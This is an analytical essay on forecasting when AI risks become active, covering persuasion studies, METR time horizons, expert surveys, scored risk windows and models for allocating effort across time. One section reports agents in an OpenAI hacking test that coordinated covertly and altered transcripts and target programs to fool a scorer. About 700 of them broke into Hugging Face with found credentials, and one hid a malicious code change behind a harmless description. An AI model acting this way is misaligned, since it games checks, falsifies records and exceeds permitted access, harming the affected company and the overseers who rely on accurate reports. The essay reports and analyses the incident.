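The results of two 2026 studies of persuasion seem to conflict. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), at AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence of influence than questionnaire answers.

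The other study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), was an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved it by 21 points.

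The second figure agrees well with Hackenburg and colleagues. AI can change people's minds when they choose to argue with it, and the covert chatbot's weak result reflects its method, not a lack of persuasive ability. A planner therefore has to say which persuasion risk the window is for. An open campaign needs people who are willing to talk to the AI. A company or government that secretly biased a popular chatbot wouldn't need that willingness, but on these figures it would have to reach 21 times as many people to produce the same total change in opinion. That may not be hard for a widely used chatbot. So a small effect on each person doesn't prove that the effect on a country is small, especially where elections are close, although people can change their opinion on one economic policy without changing their vote.

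Incident reports are of little help in dating harm from AI persuasion. People persuaded by a chatbot have no reason to report it, and may not even know if the persuasion was covert, whereas a company usually finds out eventually that its data has been stolen. The experiments are good evidence that the ability existed by June 2026, but it is much harder to establish whether and when it began to do serious harm than it is for cyberattack.

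### Trend lines and METR's time horizon

Tests, trials and incidents are all evidence about systems that already exist. To estimate when a risk will become active, planners need a way to project forward, and the best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon.

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is how long the tasks take a skilled person, not how long the model takes to finish them or how long it can work before it stops.

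The horizon comes from a curve that METR fits to the results. If *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time that a task takes a person, and *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, the chance of success is

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

When *t* equals *h*, *t/h* is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever *b* is. Suppose *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter that long, which take people just under 7 hours. It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks 1/99 as long as the horizon, or about 16 minutes. The success rate that matters depends on the risk. A criminal who can attack a thousand companies needs only a few successes, but an AI system trying to sabotage its developer undetected might have just one chance.

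In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025 and reach up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had reported the same pace, up from about threefold annually before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure showed no such slowdown.

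To turn the trend into a window, a planner multiplies the number of remaining doublings by the time each one takes. The target could be a horizon of one month of full-time work, about 167 hours.

1. 167 hours is about 6.2 times 27 hours.
2. Growing 6.2 times takes about 2.6 doublings, because 2 to the power 2.6 is about 6.
3. At 3.6 months each, the doublings take about nine and a half months, which leads to September 2027.
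4. If growth fell back to threefold a year, each doubling would take about 7.6 months, and the date would be July 2028.

This is a more transparent way to build a window than choosing its start and end years by intuition, because readers can see which assumption moves the date. But the date applies only to an ability at software tasks. Nobody has shown what a one-month horizon would mean for biological weapons or fraud, and the safety frameworks described earlier don't state their thresholds in hours.

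It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of a chart of software engineering tasks to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them. A planner has more reason to apply a fast trend to cyberattacks, where it is clear whether an exploit works, than to laboratory biology or political persuasion.

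The measure also needs longer tasks as models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months may exceed the new tasks too before that work is done.

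After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a weakly defended network in April, AISI warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. Zero Energy was a harder network, but two models got perfect scores the first time AISI used it, so AISI could compare them only on time and cost.

If a model fails a well-made test, planners have some grounds for saying that a risk isn't active yet. Once every new model passes, passing shows only a minimum level of ability, and planners have to argue from safeguards or attackers' behaviour instead, both of which are harder to measure.

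### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on limited evidence, they may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a risk may arrive before society is ready for it, or it may be too late to reduce the harm.

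How much evidence a planner needs before acting depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a share *e* of a loss *L*, which has probability *p* if nobody acts. Leaving aside other uses for the money, the measure is worth its cost when *p × e × L* is greater than *C*, so *p* must be greater than *C / (e × L)*. If a $1 million measure would prevent half of a $4 million fraud, it is worth its cost only if the fraud is more likely than not. If it would prevent half of a $200 million loss, any probability above 1% is enough.

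Losses from an epidemic could be enormous, so even a very low probability justifies cheap precautions. If the biology trial moves a planner's probability of uplift from 50% to 22% or 40%, it is still far above that threshold. The same change could decide whether precautions against a modest fraud are justified. However, a large enough loss makes almost any precaution look worthwhile, including bad ones. The formula is useful only if the planner honestly estimates *e*, the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, and counts any damage done by the measure itself as part of *C*.

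Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, argues that in the most serious cases the evidence will not arrive in time. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives a chance of about 50% that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, with the outcome depending on what people do over the next two to ten years. Irving does not claim that this figure is precise, and offers it as a sign of how many basic disagreements remain open. Irving argues that people should not expect to settle these disagreements before it is too late to change course, so they have to act under uncertainty and should pause AI development now.

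The argument is convincing for risks where the first clear proof would be the catastrophe itself. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, where the evidence arrived in stages: test results on a weakly defended network in April, record numbers of software fixes by September, a rise in attacks in November and test results on a much harder network in December. Each stage left time for some response. The NCSC responded to AISI's December results without waiting for criminals to repeat them. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for all of them.

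Irving's premise also does not lead to a pause by itself. People who agree that the answers will come too late can still disagree about whether to stop development, build defences or spend more on research, because they expect different benefits and drawbacks from each. The premise does rule out treating missing evidence as a reason to put a risk in a later group. If nobody can narrow a window of two to ten years, there still needs to be a plan for the risk becoming active in two.

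Planners can also commission some of the evidence in advance. The volunteers in Hong and colleagues' study finished in August 2025, but the paper appeared in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones they used. A funder who wants to know how much the models of late 2027 help novices in a laboratory should recruit staff and rent bench space before those models exist.

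## Expert forecasts and how dated predictions have turned out

Planners can't test models that don't exist yet, so for later risks they depend on expert judgement. AI experts have no long run of similar cases to go by, so it makes sense to check how their past forecasts turned out before relying on new ones.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 participants from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them clear up misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most senior.

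The questions covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and the experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical efforts that are worth the cost.

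Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The weapons category covers only cases where a person uses AI as a tool. Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception or self-copying, which could also cause mass harm by accident or because an AI system has the wrong goals. With pragmatic measures, both figures fell to 12%. Environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

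In this study, a catastrophe means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage that is hard to quantify, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The first two thresholds are equivalent only if one death counts the same as $100,000. A computer failure that costs more than $100 billion but kills nobody would count as a catastrophe, so the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is the chance of crossing any of these thresholds, not the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first tried a financial threshold of $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

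The estimates also call for caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk with no known record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks. The plausible ranges for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap so much that they don't show which risk ranks higher. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters. One tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

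The study also doesn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the catastrophes always happened together, it would be no higher than the largest figure for any single risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated but did not ask how strongly.

The main problem for a planner who wants dates is that the study uses a single five-year horizon. A 21.5% chance over five years could mean about 4.7% in each year, or almost no danger until 2030 and a great deal then. Two risks with the same figure could therefore have very different windows, so planners can use the figures to rank risks but not to date them. The study also estimates the chance of catastrophe, whereas a risk becomes active once serious harm is possible in practice. For example, the study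 gives false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, although the wiki's model already counts disinformation as active.

### AI risks at two and ten years

Asking about two time horizons gives some information about timing. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 people to rate 33 risks of every kind, including wars and floods, over two years and over ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th for the period to 2028 and 5th for the period to 2036, the sharpest rise of any risk. A planner could take this to mean that respondents expect serious harm from AI to begin between those dates.

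But the same survey ranked adverse outcomes of AI 8th for 2026 alone. The apparent path from 8th to 30th to 5th comes from a change of method. The 2026 ranking counts how many people chose each risk as the top one, and 4% were enough to put AI 8th. The other two rankings use severity scores, which a small group of very worried people can hardly change.

The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may think that harm from AI is still distant, or they may count it under other headings, such as misinformation, which came 2nd. If the second is true, the rank reflects the survey's categories and is weak evidence about timing. Ranks are also relative, so a risk can move up without becoming any worse. Economic conflict between countries falls from 1st at two years to 19th at ten, which moves every risk it drops below up a place.

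### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

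In August 2025, Todd joined a panel that makes formal forecasts about AI. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more ambitious than most of the panel's forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

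The largest error was about mathematics research. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd gives two reasons for making early forecasts that were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether this would last and often chose a figure about halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also tended to extrapolate by adding when multiplying would have been better. For example, if a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% two years later, while doubling every six months gives 64%. Scores can't keep doubling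 all the way to 100%, but doubling is the better guide while they are low.

Revenue forecasts were also too low, though by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds none.

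Todd has argued since March 2025 that AI could match human abilities by 2030, so these results support a position Todd already held. But Todd also reports personal errors: two of the panel forecasts were much too slow, and one about revenue may turn out too high, though it is still within Todd's range. The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Benchmarks take up much of the comparison because they are easy to score and rose very fast in this period.

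*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For instance, they had predicted that the best score on a software repair benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. With the data available by July 2026, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

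At 65% of the pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expect a later date because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow. They graded their own predictions but published the full list with the results. Todd puts the pace slightly higher, at 70% to 90%, and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

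AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results for prominent people. Of the five public predictions it had settled by August 2026, four were wrong because their dates were too early. These were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. These results are also more consistent with Todd's than they first appear, since a leader who is always six months too optimistic misses every deadline.

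### Two opposite errors about biology

Forecasts about AI and biological weapons have been wrong in both directions. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about a test in which virologists work out what has gone wrong in an experiment. Most did not expect AI to match the best team of virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

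The median expert put the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI already had this ability, so the experts' estimates implied a risk five times their baseline.

However, the conditional figures don't fit together very well. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That is lower than the 1.5% for passing a test of questions about experiments, although making a virus is a far more dangerous ability. The difference is probably noise, and planners should treat both figures as rough signs of concern.

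Forecasters made the opposite error about the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5% did. For the novices without AI, the median forecast was 12% and the result was just under 7%.

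Superforecasters came closest, predicting success rates of 16% with AI and 8% without it, and virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%. Yet the virologists predicted the smallest relative advantage for AI, a third more successes, while the superforecasters expected twice as many. The virologists seem mainly to have underestimated how hard laboratory work is for beginners, perhaps because they no longer find it hard themselves.

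These forecasters also estimated the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, months after o3 had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, but it suggests that people do not always raise their estimates as much as they said they would once a condition is met. After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%.

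The same forecasters now expect 7% of novices using AI to succeed if researchers repeat the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. This is very slow growth compared with the gains on benchmarks. A trial with current models would show whether the forecasters have learned something about laboratory work or have overcorrected.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The wiki's model gives 2028 to 2040 as the window for AI systems that "coordinate against humans". In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together without permission, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had exchanged.

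OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve hidden data called a flag. By mistake, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into in the intended way.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store and could see traces of one another's activity there. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task created a folder in the store and used the folder's name to ask for help. Other agents found it and replied in the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting messages, and by 13 July the resulting message board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

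Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the intended method. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

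The agents divided up the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, some to replace the target programs with easier ones and others to alter the transcripts or the scoring. The agents developed rules for putting shared work on hold, and later some signed their messages cryptographically so that others could not impersonate them. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would let the rest learn how the scorer worked.

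This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for the platform on the open internet. The next day, agents got into its servers, mostly to look for information about the scorer. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July.

This was clearly large-scale coordination. It was certainly "against humans" in the sense that it went against people's interests and instructions. The agents broke into a company's systems and shared its private data with one another, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. But METR found no sign that they wanted to harm people or take power from them. In the cases it saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automated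 scorer, "not humans".

That finding is less certain than it sounds because the investigators could not read everything and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable about deception. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Code reviewers rely on such descriptions.

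Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a more serious view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) points out that the methods for fooling the scorer also altered records that people might read. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool people. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, Cotra writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

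This figure, like the wiki's "60-80% to threshold", is on a scale that nobody has defined. Cotra also makes a testable prediction that, within about six months of August 2026, the best agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. If so, the full ability to coordinate against humans would arrive in early 2027, still before the wiki's window opens.

The definition of activation used here does not require a shared intention to oppose humans, since serious harm is possible without one. The wiki's phrase suggests a narrower standard, that systems jointly resist human control. The incident seems to meet the definition used here but only part of the wiki's standard.

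### The wiki's windows, scored

The table compares seven of the model's windows with events up to December 2026. "In part" means something close to the stated risk has happened.

| Risk | Predicted window | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that finds unknown software flaws by itself | 2025–2027 | Claude Mythos Preview found flaws and built sophisticated exploits unaided in April 2026 | On time | A lower standard of ability would give an earlier date |
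| Help with making biological weapons | 2025–2027 | Mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage; Anthropic treated a newer model as reaching its lower weapons threshold in September 2026 | Undecided | The trial used older models, and a company's precaution does not prove uplift |
| Mass unemployment crisis | 2026–2030 | No large effect on employment, according to Todd | Undecided | Four years of the window remain |
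| Loss of human expertise through reliance on AI | 2026–2032 | No clear starting point | Impossible to score | The loss may have begun without anyone measuring it |
| AI that hides its intentions from its trainers | From 2027 | Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in July 2026 | Early, in part | They were trying to fool an automated scorer |
| AI systems that coordinate against humans | 2028–2040 | About 1,200 agents worked together and about 700 attacked a company in July 2026 | 18 months early, in part | They had no known aim of opposing humans |
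| AI that improves AI | 2030–2045 | Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research | Three years early, in part | The statement relied partly on progress the company expected |

Three of the seven risks arrived early and none arrived late, but this doesn't show that the model's dates are generally too late. None of the seven windows had closed by December 2026, so a risk with a window opening in 2028, for example, could have arrived early but couldn't yet be overdue. Repeating the exercise in 2031 could also reveal late arrivals, starting with mass unemployment.

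Whether AI's effect on AI research seems early or late depends on the forecast it is compared with. Anthropic's statement came more than three years before the start of the wiki's predicted window. But Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was speeding up AI research less than *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025. They lowered their estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, and by their revised estimate it reached the scenario's original starting level only at the end of that year. Both comparisons can be right, because the wiki expected the change in the 2030s and the scenario expected it almost at once.

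The evidence on jobs is mixed as well. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. This is still a small share, and a worker who gets help with some tasks usually keeps the job. A mass unemployment crisis would require employers to replace workers much faster than new jobs appear. The Delphi experts still gave unemployment and inequality together an 11% chance of catastrophe by late 2030, even with pragmatic measures.

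The row on human expertise can't be scored because the model doesn't include an event or measurement that would settle it. Expert opinion doesn't help much. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th of 24 when Saeri and colleagues asked all their participants to name their three main concerns, but 20th in the severity estimates, which came only from people who knew the subject.

### How wide a window has to be

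A two-year error is small for a forecast about 2045 but very large for one about next year, so it is better to compare how long people expected to wait with how long they did wait. The table counts Todd's panel forecasts from August 2025, when Todd joined.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Expected wait divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (survey of AI researchers) | About 29 years | 21 months, if the September 2026 solution holds | About 17 |
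| AI gets nearly full marks on FrontierMath (Todd) | 4.4 to 5.4 years | 13 months | 4 to 5 |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks (most forecasters) | 16 months | 8 months | 2 |
| Measured progress in *AI 2027* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | 1 year | 16 to 18 months | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Company leaders' predictions (Todd) | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 0.33 to 1 |

Suppose a planner's best guess is that a risk will become active in *L* years. The window should open after *L*/5 years to allow for an error like the one about FrontierMath, and stay open until about 1.5 × *L* years to allow for one like that in *AI 2027*. It is then about 1.3 × *L* years wide. For a risk expected in ten years, it runs from two to 15 years from now. A three-year window, like the wiki's near-term ones, is wide enough only for risks expected within about two years and four months.

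Even this would not have covered the survey about mathematics. With a factor of 17, the window for a risk expected in ten years would open in seven months. A planner who allowed for errors of that size in every forecast would treat almost every risk as imminent, so it seems better to accept that a few forecasts will fail badly.

The wiki's windows already allow for some error, so the same factors can be applied to the start and end of each window, counting from the page's last edit in December 2025.

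1. The window for coordination opened two years ahead. A fifth of that is just under five months, so the new opening is May 2026.
2. The window for AI that improves AI opened four years ahead. A fifth of that is nearly ten months, which gives October 2026.
3. The two windows closed 15 and 20 years ahead. Multiplied by 1.5, these become 22.5 and 30 years, so the windows close in 2048 and 2055.

Both of the 2026 events then fall inside their windows, if they count as activation. This is mildly encouraging, because the factor of five came from a mathematics benchmark and not from these two cases. But the cases stand out because they were surprises, so they can't show that five is the right factor for other risks.

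The errors also differ by type of risk. Abilities that a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems, have mostly arrived earlier than expected. Predictions that depend on beginners' skill in a laboratory, or on employers changing how they work, have more often been too early or too high. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on customers' decisions but grew faster than most people predicted.

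For automated hacking or AI research, a planner should therefore extend the window mainly towards the present. For mass unemployment, there is a better case for extending it later, from the end of 2030 to about mid-2033. For biological weapons, the window should extend in both directions, because a malicious expert may mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply quickly, while a novice also lacks practical skill. These conclusions are based on about two years of unusually fast progress, and if progress slows, developments could start to arrive later than forecast instead of earlier.

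Windows this wide make it harder to sort risks by time. With the new dates, the windows for coordination and for AI that improves AI both open in 2026, in the middle of the wiki's near-term period, and stay open for more than 20 years. A planner can't tell from a pair of dates whether the chance of activation in the first two years is 2% or 40%, and would need a probability for each year to decide how much to do now.

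## Why an earlier risk can deserve more effort at the margin

It is often a mistake to divide money across years in proportion to the probability that a risk becomes active in each, because this ignores how much work other people will have done by then. For example, if a risk were four times as likely to become active after 2035 as before, a proportional split would put four fifths of the money into preparing for the later dates.

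Suppose a student has an exam coming but doesn't know when. It has a 20% chance of being on Friday and an 80% chance of being in ten weeks, and the two versions cover different chapters. The student expects to fit in five hours of revision for the Friday version or 50 for the later one. If an extra hour is worth ten times as much on top of five hours as on top of 50, an hour tonight is worth 0.2 / 5 = 0.04 on Friday's chapters and 0.8 / 50 = 0.016 on the others, so the student should spend it on the less likely exam.

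The example depends on *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra unit of work on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before. The quantity to compare is *marginal value*, the good done by one more unit of money or work, given what people will spend anyway.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies this reasoning to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, with AI as the main example. Nobody knows when the danger will come. If it comes early, only people working now can prepare for it, and they will have less time and probably be fewer in number than those who could prepare for a late danger. Because returns diminish, an extra year of work therefore does more good in the early scenario than in the late one.

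The paper compares two problems. *S* (soon) is making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and *L* (later) is making it safe if such AI arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. The paper models the direct value of work on either problem, *X*, as follows.

1. The value of one more unit of work is *v(X) = p(X) × m(X)*, where *p(X)* is the chance of facing the problem and *m(X)* is the chance that the extra unit solves it.
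2. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of *r(X)*, the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. The slope of a logarithm is 1/*r*, so an extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/*r(X)*.
3. Work done today may miss the point, because people can't yet see what the problem will look like. *n(X)* measures how relevant today's work is, so *m(X)* is proportional to *n(X) / r(X)*.
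4. Dividing one value by the other gives *v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)*.

The logarithm comes from not knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose it seems equally likely to take ten, a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand researcher-years. Going from ten researcher-years to a hundred is then as likely to solve it as going from a hundred to a thousand, but takes a tenth of the work.

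This model assumes that work today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also built a growth model in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If people have done *h(X)* units so far, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/*h(X)*, and the total stays higher by that fraction until the solution is needed. With logarithmic returns, a given percentage increase is worth the same whatever the final total. The date therefore matters only through the probabilities, and *v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)*.

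Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates of the four ratios.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p(S)/p(L)* | Chance of AI soon and chance of AI later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n(S)/n(L)* | Relevance of today's work to each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r(L)/r(S)* | Total work on each problem, past and future | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
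| *h(L)/h(S)* | Work already done on each problem | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as work on the later one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the soon one. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in different directions and expects the truth to lie somewhere between them.

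The models disagree because they differ on how likely early AI has to be before work on it is the better choice. If AI comes in one of the two periods and the other estimates stay at their medians, the direct model favours the soon problem when its chance is above 1 in 16, or about 6%. The growth model requires a chance above 1 in 4, or 25%. The median estimate of 0.22 is equivalent to a chance of 18%, which lies between these thresholds.

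Cotton-Barratt also concludes that work on the later problem is useful mainly because it attracts more work. This fits Toby Ord's 2014 advice to build the field first and leave most direct research until later.

### How fragile the result is

Multiplying all the lowest estimates gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153. Under the direct model, work on the soon problem could therefore be anywhere from about an eighth as valuable as work on the later one to 153 times as valuable. The growth model's range is 0.17 to 17. These extremes probably overstate the disagreement, since no one person necessarily gave the lowest or highest answer to every question. But Cotton-Barratt warns that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion.

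Uncertainty about future work also affects the result, even if the average estimate is right. Strictly, the calculation should use the expected value of 1/*r*. Suppose *r*, the ratio of work on the later problem to work on the soon one, is equally likely to be 2 or 18. Its average is 10, the same as the median estimate. But the average of 1/2 and 1/18 is about 0.28, equivalent to a ratio of only 3.6. The soon problem's advantage therefore falls from 3.3 to about 1.2, because the later problem might stay neglected.

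The result is just as sensitive to the assumption of logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt admits does "quite a bit of work". If marginal value fell with the square root of *r* instead, ten times as much work would reduce it only by a factor of about 3.2, and the direct model would give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1.05, which is practically a tie. Some work may not have diminishing returns at first. A treaty is of little use until the main countries have signed it, so an early deadline that leaves time only for the opening talks makes the effort less valuable.

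Comparing two different risks requires more terms. Cotton-Barratt's full version includes a factor for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty, but it is usually small. If the difficulty of one problem is spread over six orders of magnitude and that of the other over three, the factor is only 2. The size of the harm can matter far more. Both models compare ways of preventing an existential catastrophe, so a planner who used them to compare voice fraud with an engineered epidemic would have to multiply each risk's result by the harm it could cause.

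The argument also works best for dangers with a deadline, after which more work is useless. Fraud has no such deadline, because people can keep improving defences after it becomes active. Its early arrival therefore does not mean that it will receive little work in total. The argument is a reason to prioritise a near-term catastrophe over a distant one of similar size, but a much weaker reason to prioritise harms that are already happening.

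### What changes when early AI looks likely

In 2015, almost everyone agreed that AI was much more likely to come later than soon, according to Cotton-Barratt, who used a 1% chance of AI soon as an example. Views have changed a lot since then. In a 2026 interview, for example, Wiblin reports that Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress is 2038, and that Ord can't rule out its arrival within nine months. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period ends in 2035, so a planner with dates like these might think AI is about equally likely to arrive before or after then.

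If the ratio is 1 instead of 0.22 and the other medians stay the same, the direct model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both now favour work on early AI. Forecasters have recently tended to expect AI abilities later than they arrived, and correcting for this would raise both figures further.

But the other medians must have changed too, because a belief in early AI also attracts people to work on it. This raises *r(S)* and *h(S)* and makes each additional person less valuable. If people have done three times as much work on early scenarios as on late ones, *h(L)/h(S)* is 1/3 rather than 3. At even odds, the growth model then gives 1/3, which clearly favours the later problem. The direct model is less affected, as long as the later problem will still get more work in total before it needs a solution.

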